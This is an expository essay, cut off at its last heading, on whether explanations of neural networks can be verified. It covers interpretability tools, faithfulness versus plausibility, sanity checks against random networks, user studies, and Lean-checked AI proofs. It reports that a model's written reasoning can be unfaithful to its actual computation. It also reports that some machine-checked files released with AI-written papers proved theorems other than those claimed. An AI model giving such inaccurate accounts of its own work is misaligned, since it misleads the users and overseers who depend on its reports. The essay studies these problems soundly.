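# Whether explanations produced by learned models can be verified step by step

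## What counts as an explanation of a model, and as checking one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Its developers can read every weight and still not know why it gave one answer and not another. An explanation of a model is a set of claims, in words or as a diagram or a program, about how or why the model produced an output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) follows the philosophy of science in treating an explanation as the answer to a "why" question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such answers inside the network.

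Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a small example that raises most of the difficulties. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Suppose a user asks this as a question, and the model answers "Austin" and adds that it first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The answer is right, but checking whether the added sentence truly describes how the model got there requires knowing something about what happens inside the model.

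### From Dallas to Austin, layer by layer

Claude, like most language models, is a transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Each token position then carries its own running list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream.

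The layers then work on the stream in order, and each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that a head at the last word of the prompt can fetch something from the position of "Dallas" and put it where the next word has to come from. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles one position at a time and passes that position's numbers through a wide row of simple units, the neurons. Both parts read from the stream and add their result to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer does this:

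$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{this and earlier positions})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_{\text{pre}}$ is the stream at one position as it enters the layer, $h$ runs over the attention heads, and $x_{\text{next}}$ is the input to the next layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 such layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in this case "Austin" scores highest. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input.

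Since every part only adds to the stream, the stream at any point is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. A researcher can therefore ask how much each part contributed. But many parts share the same space. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

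### Features, and the devices for reading them

Individual neurons in language models are mostly hard to interpret, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. This is probably a result of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input (such as "this concerns Texas") that the network represents, often as a direction among its activations rather than as a single neuron.

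A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to recover such features. It takes an activation $x$, turns it into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, none of them negative, and rebuilds the original from $z$. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the rebuilt activation and the quantity that training makes small:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

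The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most of them to zero. If this works, a dense list of numbers becomes a few active features, and a person can try to name each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It takes what goes into an MLP and tries to produce what comes out, so the first term of its loss becomes $\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$. A sparse autoencoder therefore describes a state of the network, while a transcoder imitates a piece of its computation. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted the imitation because of what happens between features. If a sparse autoencoder supplies the features on both sides of an MLP, the link between two of them runs through a great many neurons and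 changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position splits into two factors:

$$z_i \,\left(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\right)$$

The factor $z_i$ is how active the earlier feature is on this input. The factor in brackets measures how well the direction feature $i$ writes matches the direction feature $j$ reads. Because this second factor is the same for all inputs, it lets us say something about the model in general, whereas a test on one prompt would only show what happened on that prompt.

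The features themselves are often readable, but any label for one is a claim that can be slightly wrong. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, judged them without knowing which were which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's. The tokens with the strongest direct effect on one transcoder feature in the small model GPT-2 are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they interpreted it as a feature for Polish surnames. The label is fair, though "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

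Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace all of a model's MLPs with transcoders to build a more readable stand-in, which they call a replacement model. They use a transcoder variant whose features can write to every later layer. For an 18-layer test model, their largest replacement model picked the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. People outside the company that trained a model can now use such tools too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

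Researchers still dispute how much of what these devices find belongs to the original network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against taking a sparse autoencoder's features as the only true set, because training on reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two properties that always occur together in the data. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features track one neuron of the original MLP. In late layers of the Gemma models, these neuron-like features make up 58 to 83 percent of feature activity. The remaining features vary more between training runs and match the original MLP's behaviour less well. So "there is a Texas feature" is primarily a claim about the replacement, and applying it to the original model requires further evidence.

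### Who does the explaining

People use the word "explanation" for the output of three very different processes.

The kind of explanation most users see is the model's own written reasoning, which may come before the answer as a chain of thought or after it as a justification. The model generates this reasoning one token at a time, like all its other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text describes the activations behind it. The sentence about Texas is an example of this kind.

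Researchers write accounts of circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out particular tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues draw the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly active features and tokens and whose arrows show how strongly one node influences another. Even after an algorithm prunes it, the graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The diagram is readable because Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and named the groups. They treat the graph as a source of hypotheses about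 Claude because it describes the replacement model rather than Claude itself.

The newest explanations come from a second model that describes the activations of the first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a paragraph of text and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text. For the Dallas prompt, the paragraph would ideally mention Texas. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text can't be checked directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so the method tests how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. The training doesn't directly reward truth, and some of the claims in the text are false.

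The chain of thought purports to describe a whole line of reasoning, the circuit account describes selected parts of a computation and how they connect, and the paragraph about an activation describes one state at one position. Because these explanations describe different things, a test that suits one may be useless for the others.

### Right, valid, plausible, faithful

The user who reads "Austin" and the sentence about Texas can use an atlas to check whether the answer is right, without knowing anything about neural networks.

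One can also decide without looking at the model whether each step is valid, meaning that it follows from what precedes it. For example, if Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, then Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. But an explanation can easily have valid steps without a right answer, or the reverse. A model might write that Dallas is in Texas, that the capital of Texas is Houston, and that the answer is therefore Houston. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false. Or the model might write that Dallas is in Texas, that Austin is a city in Texas, and that the answer is therefore Austin. The premises and the answer are true, but the last step is invalid because the same argument would also give El Paso, another city in Texas.

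An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, so plausibility depends on the reader as much as on the text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes plausibility as the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, regardless of the quality of the underlying reasoning. The Houston version will convince someone who doesn't know the capital of Texas. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, cites two studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

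The hardest criterion is faithfulness, which requires an explanation to be true to the computation the model actually performed. Suppose that Claude's training text had linked Dallas, capitals and Austin so often that the network produced "Austin" directly, without representing Texas. The sentence about Texas would then be unfaithful, even though the answer was right, the steps were valid and nearly everybody found it convincing. If a network did represent Texas but then picked the wrong city, the Houston explanation would be a faithful account of a mistake, and much more useful to anyone trying to repair the model. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, argue that false but convincing explanations are dangerous because they create unsupported confidence.

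Lindsey and colleagues found that the real model used both a path through Texas and a shortcut that ran alongside it. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation "I went through Texas" is therefore true of part of the computation but omits the rest. Faithfulness seems to come in degrees, and an explanation can mislead even if none of its steps is false.

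Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness, which is faithfulness in the strict sense, also requires the explanation's intermediate stages to closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. A table of American cities and their state capitals could match Claude's answer to every question like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The table would be behaviourally faithful, but it would not show whether Claude identifies Texas as an intermediate step.

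This kind also can't be read directly from the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that because the decision process is not directly observable, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Every number in the model can be inspected, but the numbers aren't labelled, so someone has to construct a higher-level description of them before a claim such as "it went through Texas" can be checked. One proxy gives fairly encouraging results for written explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so they evidently carry information about how the model decides. However, the test measures how well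 explanations help predict outputs, and an explanation can help without describing the steps correctly.

### What it takes to verify a claim

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a definition of verifiability meant to cover every sort of model. A claim about a model is verifiable if there is a method for determining whether it accurately characterises the model's behaviour, and if the intended audience accepts that method as "epistemically adequate", meaning good enough to yield knowledge. Mathematical derivation, experiment, logical inference and computation can all qualify. Merry and colleagues also separate the hypothesis from the evidence. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and leave the clinical trials to a pharmacologist. Similarly, a user can understand the claim that the model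 "went through Texas" while a researcher examines the features.

The definition requires that a method for checking a claim exist, not that anyone has used it, so a verifiable claim may well be false. It also covers only the model, not the world outside it. Merry and colleagues accept that an explanation can be complete and valid even if the model it explains is wrong about everything. They leave open how good or useful an explanation is, how much work it takes to produce and check one, and how large a model can be before that work becomes intractable. Their worked example is a formula for heart-disease risk with 12 predictors, which is far smaller than a model like Claude.

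I would add the audience to that list.

 

The weakest point of the definition is its reliance on the audience. Merry and colleagues compare it with peer review, where each community has its own standards and applies them consistently. That works if the standards are good, but an audience that accepted fluent prose as proof would count every plausible explanation as verified, even if it was unfaithful to the model. Someone could also take "behaviour" to mean only outputs, verify the table of cities and capitals, and stop there, although Merry and colleagues have in mind claims about what a model's components do.

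So the definition leaves the audience to decide which methods are adequate for a claim like the one about Texas. One possible answer is that some explanations are self-evident, meaning that a competent reader could settle whether they are true just by reading them, as with a short proof. The other is that reading shows at most whether the steps make sense, and that establishing faithfulness takes a chain of checks, each on a claim narrow enough to test separately. For the Dallas question, someone would have to check that the model represented Texas at all, that "Dallas" caused it to do so, that the representation of Texas raised the score of "Austin", and that these steps together account for the answer.

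## Whether an explanation can be checked by reading it

An explanation is self-evident only if a competent reader can accept it on reading and reject a false version without any further test. The sum 317 + 205 = 522 meets this standard, because anyone who adds the digits will reject 532. The model's sentence about Texas doesn't, because a network that had only memorised "Austin" could produce the same sentence.

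Readers can easily mistake familiarity, simplicity or persuasiveness for self-evidence. Many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the idea is familiar, while few have seen the sum above, which they can check by reading it. "The model went through Texas" is a simple sentence but gives a reader nothing to check, whereas a patient reader can check every step of a page of long multiplication. Persuasiveness is the hardest to distinguish from self-evidence, because being convinced feels the same whether the explanation is true or false.

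### Descartes on intuition and deduction

René Descartes gave a classic form to the old idea that some truths can be recognized just by considering them carefully. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished around 1628 and which was published after his death, he allowed two routes to certain knowledge. In intuition, a clear and attentive mind grasps something so easily and distinctly that no doubt remains, for example that a triangle has three sides. In deduction, the mind infers what necessarily follows from things it already knows for certain.

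Descartes's example of an inference is that 2 + 2 equals 3 + 1. The thinker has to see that 2 + 2 makes 4, that 3 + 1 makes 4, and that the conclusion follows from these two facts. The thinker can see a chain this short all at once, but has to go through a long one link by link and remember at the end that every earlier link held, so he wrote that deduction gets its certainty partly from memory. In the seventh rule, he recommends running through the chain repeatedly until one can take in nearly all of it at once.

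A written explanation relieves the reader of some of the need to remember earlier steps. But Descartes' chains start from premises that a person can grasp just by thinking. An explanation of a neural network includes at least one premise about what a particular machine did, which the reader can't confirm by studying the sentence. His account therefore applies to checking whether steps are valid, but it applies to checking whether they are faithful to what the machine did only if the text includes the machine itself.

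### The case for reading

One argument for relying on reading is that many of a model's behaviors have faithful explanations short enough to write down, that a competent reader can follow them, and that a reader who follows an explanation would notice if it were false. If all three claims hold, separate tests would only confirm what the reader has already seen.

The argument works best for a small regression model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used one to predict the prices, in dollars, of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York:

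$$\text{price} = a + 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + b \times \text{square feet}$$

Here the explanation and the model are the same thing. A reader can check the claim that an extra bathroom adds 350,000 dollars to the prediction by looking at the equation, and only has to trust that the computer runs the equation shown on the screen. Merry and colleagues nevertheless object to treating all such models as explainable by definition. They trace this habit to the attitude "we know it when we see it", which no regulator can audit. Under their criterion, a large regression model might fail while a neural network with few connections passes.

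In four experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the same apartments and the same predictions, and varied mainly whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see the coefficients in its equation. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature equation were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw the eight-feature equation were the worst, behind even those who saw no equation. The participants were laypeople, and a statistician would surely do better, but eight terms is very few compared with the number in a neural network.

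The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because its equation counts bathrooms without comparing them with bedrooms. People who could see the equation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, and the result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. The difference essentially disappeared when participants saw a note on the screen that the apartment was unusual, so the equation had probably distracted them from the apartment. The equation was a complete and faithful explanation that showed the cause of the error, but seeing it didn't help people notice the error.

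For large networks, the earlier parts of the argument are also hard to check by reading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, far fewer than even a pruned attribution graph usually contains. A researcher can shorten the account by grouping nodes and dropping weak arrows, but then the reader can't see what is missing. Written reasoning is easier to follow, but readers are bad at identifying which steps mattered.

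### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Researchers can test whether readers would notice a false explanation by producing one on purpose. They take a network with the same design as the trained one, give it random weights so that it has learned nothing, and run the same explanation method on it. If the result looks as good as the trained network's explanation, then the appearance of that explanation is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

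Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations of image classifiers change when the 
classifier's weights are randomised. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, $E(x) = \partial S / \partial x$, which measures how much the score $S$ for a class changes when each pixel of the image $x$ changes slightly. They randomised the weights of trained networks block by block, from the output back to the input. The gradient maps changed, as they should, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same however many blocks were randomised.

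With other methods, randomising the network changed the maps in ways that a viewer could miss but statistics could detect. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A viewer could still make out the bird from a photograph in the method's map after several blocks of the network had become random. But the randomisation had scrambled the signs of the pixel scores, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

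In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they got more than 95 percent of the labels right, which is possible only by memorising them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. The researchers attribute this to such maps mostly tracing edges. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures, so a viewer can recognise a bird in a map just because the photograph contains one.

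Researchers have since begun using the weight-randomisation test to vet new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own saliency maps change a great deal when the weights are randomised.

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder can carry a label in words and a score for how well the label fits. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first had all its weights replaced with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of the originals. The second was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also fed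 the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that there was nothing consistent to find.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model, labeled each feature based on texts that activated it. The same model then saw texts with certain tokens marked and predicted, from the label alone, whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model they studied, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Trained and untrained versions differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that such scores did separate trained from random transformers with a single layer. The problem therefore seems to get worse with size, and large models are the ones people most want explained.

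The labels for the random networks weren't necessarily false, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the untrained networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few, and this didn't change much with depth. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. A label such as "the word 'the'" may describe a random network's feature perfectly well, because random layers pass on much of the structure of their input. The reader's mistake would be to take a true and readable label as a sign that the network had learned something. (The labels themselves can also change under paraphrase.)

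### Dead salmon and rival explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes from such results. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, and it found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. By analogy, a "dead salmon" in AI is an explanation that a method returns for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

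The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of many random networks. Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a network's activations. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is a probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th of $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

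With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. The first test used BERT, a language model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes at every layer told positive from negative sentences much better than chance, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. When the probes had to predict parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

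The third experiment shows that the control doesn't reject everything. It used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variance. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure was about 38 percent, and the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones. So training had added some geographic information, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, since much of it may already be present in the embeddings.

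The paper calls this kind of comparison "a low bar", because a trained network can also have several explanations that fit equally well. Its smallest example is a network with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If the researcher removes $B$ by setting it to 0, the output is still always right, so "the network answers by way of $A$" passes the test, and "the network answers by way of $B$" passes in the same way. Both explanations are short and easy to follow, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help. Reading them more carefully can't separate them from the full account either. That takes a richer set of interventions, in which the researcher also sets $A$ and $B$ individually to chosen values.

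### What reading did for the curve detectors

The best evidence in favour of reading a network's own weights comes from vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

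These neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between an early detector and a later one form a five-by-five grid. If both respond to the same orientation, the positive weights trace out a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. One can read this as an instruction to look for a line segment tangent to the curve at each point along it. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they suppress the later neuron. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation across the family of detectors.

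A picture of these weights is easy to read as "look for tangent curves", but that reading is correct only if the early neuron really detects curves, and the weights can't establish that. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a reader who had labelled it "cat" would misread every connection it has.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, so their case doesn't rest on the picture alone. Most of the arguments are tests of behaviour. Images optimised to excite one of these neurons show curves, and the photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected orientation. The neuron responds to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. If one rotates a photograph, the neuron gradually stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts. The other arguments concern the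 circuit. One is the pattern of weights, and another is that later neurons use the curve detectors to build circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, based on their understanding of how the circuit works, and it behaved much like the original.

*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a reconstructed circuit whose artificial neurons approximate the original neurons across a range of curve radii and orientations. Rebuilding a circuit is a demanding test, because someone who had misunderstood the method would probably have built one that didn't work. The reconstruction shows that the method is enough to produce roughly this behaviour, but not that the original does nothing else. Olah and colleagues say that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, and that the neurons might on rare occasions respond to something other than curves.

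Reading the weights supplied the hypothesis, but the tests are the reason to believe it. The example was also unusually easy to test. According to *Curve Detectors*, these neurons were suitable because artificial curves are simple to generate and because the neurons are only a couple of layers deep, so researchers could follow every string of neurons back to the input. Olah and colleagues think that for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning, which comes close to Descartes' deduction. They acknowledge that such statements cover far less than the behaviour of the whole model.

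### Checking the answer rather than the model

Most users want to know whether a model's answer is right and don't need to know how the model works. Reading an explanation is sometimes enough to check the answer.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people who make decisions with an AI's advice only by letting them verify that advice. Fok and Weld count an explanation as helpful if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They reviewed 29 results from earlier user studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation, and the team did better than either member alone. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the team failed to meet the standard. In the remaining three, the team met it without verifiable explanations, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its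 confidence.

The match is close enough to invite some doubt, since Fok and Weld were sorting studies whose results were already public, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. Still, their examples make the idea clear. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it judges a film review to be positive and highlights a phrase about the wonderful special effects, the reader can't confirm the judgement from that phrase, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

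Explanations that can be checked by reading have been compared to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. In a maze, for example, finding the way out can take a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that fails this check doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. The AI suggested one of four possible exits and was right 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Compared with showing only the suggested exit, highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes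 of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve alone.

When the researchers wrote the path out in words instead ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. A patient reader could have checked every step, but few people seem to have done so. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. They also accepted fewer when the error was made obvious. In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers on average. Whether people check an explanation evidently depends on how much work it takes to read, as well as on whether it can be checked.

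More recent evidence on language models is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which written explanations persuaded people of wrong answers. The theory predicts this result if the text gave readers nothing to check the answer against.

An explanation can be checked this way even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated their AI, so the highlighted path didn't describe any model's computation, but people could still use it to catch errors. Fok and Weld accept that, for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation that lets the user verify the answer is better than a faithful one that doesn't. Someone who wants to debug the model, or predict how it will handle the next maze, needs more than a correct path to the exit, because the path isn't evidence of how the model found it.

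## When checked steps add up to a checked explanation

A chain of checked steps supports its conclusion only if each step can be checked, the steps cover everything relevant, and someone checks how they combine. Suppose a researcher confirms that the word "Dallas" makes the model represent Texas, and that this raises the score of "Austin". Both tests would miss the shortcut that the model also used, so they don't show that the route through Texas fully explains the answer.

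### Parts and their combination

Merry and colleagues build these conditions into what they call an annotation hierarchy. They represent a model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose arrows carry numbers from one operation to the next. An annotation consists of a part of the graph, a hypothesis about what that part does, and evidence for the hypothesis. Leaf annotations explain the smallest parts. Composition annotations explain how those parts combine, with their own hypotheses and evidence. Together, the annotations form a tree whose root covers the whole model. The explanation has structural coverage if the leaf annotations account for every node, and compositional coverage if every combination has a valid composition annotation.

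In one example, one part of a model computes a risk factor from a patient's age and another computes one from blood pressure. Verifying both parts doesn't show whether the model adds the two factors, multiplies them, or lets one change the effect of the other.

The coefficients of PREDICT, the heart-disease formula that Merry and colleagues explain in full, show how much this can matter. In the version for women, each year of age above the average adds 0.0756 to the logarithm of the hazard, which is the rate at which heart attacks, strokes and similar events occur. Each unit of systolic blood pressure above the average adds 0.0137. Take a woman who is 15 years older than average, with blood pressure 30 units above average and everything else at the formula's baseline. Her age alone multiplies the hazard by $e^{15 \times 0.0756} \approx 3.11$, and her blood pressure alone multiplies it by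 $e^{30 \times 0.0137} \approx 1.51$. Both numbers are right, but her risk of an event within five years depends on how they combine:

| How the effects combine | Hazard relative to baseline | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| They add: 1 + 2.11 + 0.51 | 3.62 | 5.9% |
| They multiply: 3.11 × 1.51 | 4.69 | 7.6% |
| They multiply and interact: 3.11 × 1.51 × 0.82 | 3.85 | 6.3% |

PREDICT multiplies the effects and includes an interaction between age and blood pressure, because high blood pressure raises the hazard by a smaller factor in older patients. The interaction term is −0.00044 per year of age per unit of blood pressure, so for differences of 15 years and 30 units it multiplies the hazard by $e^{-0.00044 \times 15 \times 30} \approx 0.82$.

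A correct account of how the parts combine can still be useless. Merry and colleagues imagine a regression with 10,000 features. Each coefficient is easy to explain, and it is true that all 10,000 contributions add up, but a reader learns little from this beyond the fact that the model is linear. To understand the model, the reader would need the features to fall into meaningful groups, such as laboratory values or medications, and 10,000 arbitrary features may not.

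The explanation of PREDICT has 12 leaf annotations and five composition annotations. Merry and colleagues drafted it with generative AI and then checked the claims by hand, but at least one claim is wrong. The annotation for smoking gives the extra risk for ex-smokers as 15 to 25 percent, while the hazard ratios listed as its evidence, 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, correspond to 9 and 8 percent. The error doesn't affect the formula, and a reader can catch it by comparing the claim with the evidence below it. But it got through even though the explanation was short, the model was simple, and the people checking it knew the model well.

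### How errors accumulate

Small error rates add up quickly. If an argument has 100 steps that all need to be true, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, then the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

For the whole argument to be 95 percent reliable, each of its 100 steps would need a reliability $r$ such that $r^{100} = 0.95$. This gives $r \approx 0.9995$, or about one error in 1,950 steps.

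Errors are rarely independent if the same model wrote all the steps or the same person checked them. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable. If all the steps depend on one assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance of an error is only 1 percent. But if exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100, the argument is never sound. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps. An error rate of one in 2,000 per step therefore guarantees at least a 95 percent chance that all 100 steps are right, however the errors are related, and this rate is barely stricter than the one required when errors are independent.

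Correlation does more damage when it is between the checkers' mistakes. Suppose each step in a 100-step argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong before checking, and two people each miss a fifth of the errors. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of the errors survive, and the whole argument is sound about 96 percent of the time. If they miss the same errors, the second person catches nothing new, and the argument is sound about 82 percent of the time.

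### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematical proof that a computer has checked comes closest to a chain without weak steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them. In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. To use it, an author must supply a proof of P, and the kernel rejects a proof of anything merely similar. The kernel therefore checks how the steps fit together as strictly as it checks the steps themselves. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but such gaps are easy to find by searching everything the theorem depends on.

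In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Operators are rules that move the points of a space linearly. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild of the proof from its 3,753 lines of Lean. Three checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, which makes a shared bug unlikely. The auditors found no gaps among the 55,855 definitions and results behind the theorem, and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

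But a checker can't determine whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians intended. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026 proved something other than the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper.

In the invariant subspace problem, the subspace must be closed. Without that requirement, every operator would have such a subspace, because one could pick any nonzero point, apply the operator to it repeatedly, and take all finite combinations of the results. Go Check Yourself removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, and Lean no longer accepted the proof. The auditors also confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians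 had known counterexamples since the 1980s.

It helps if other people settle the formal statement before the proof is written. Lean's shared library of mathematics contained a reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a comparison program matched the theorem statement in Claude's Lean proof to the library's.

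### Following every step and surveying the whole

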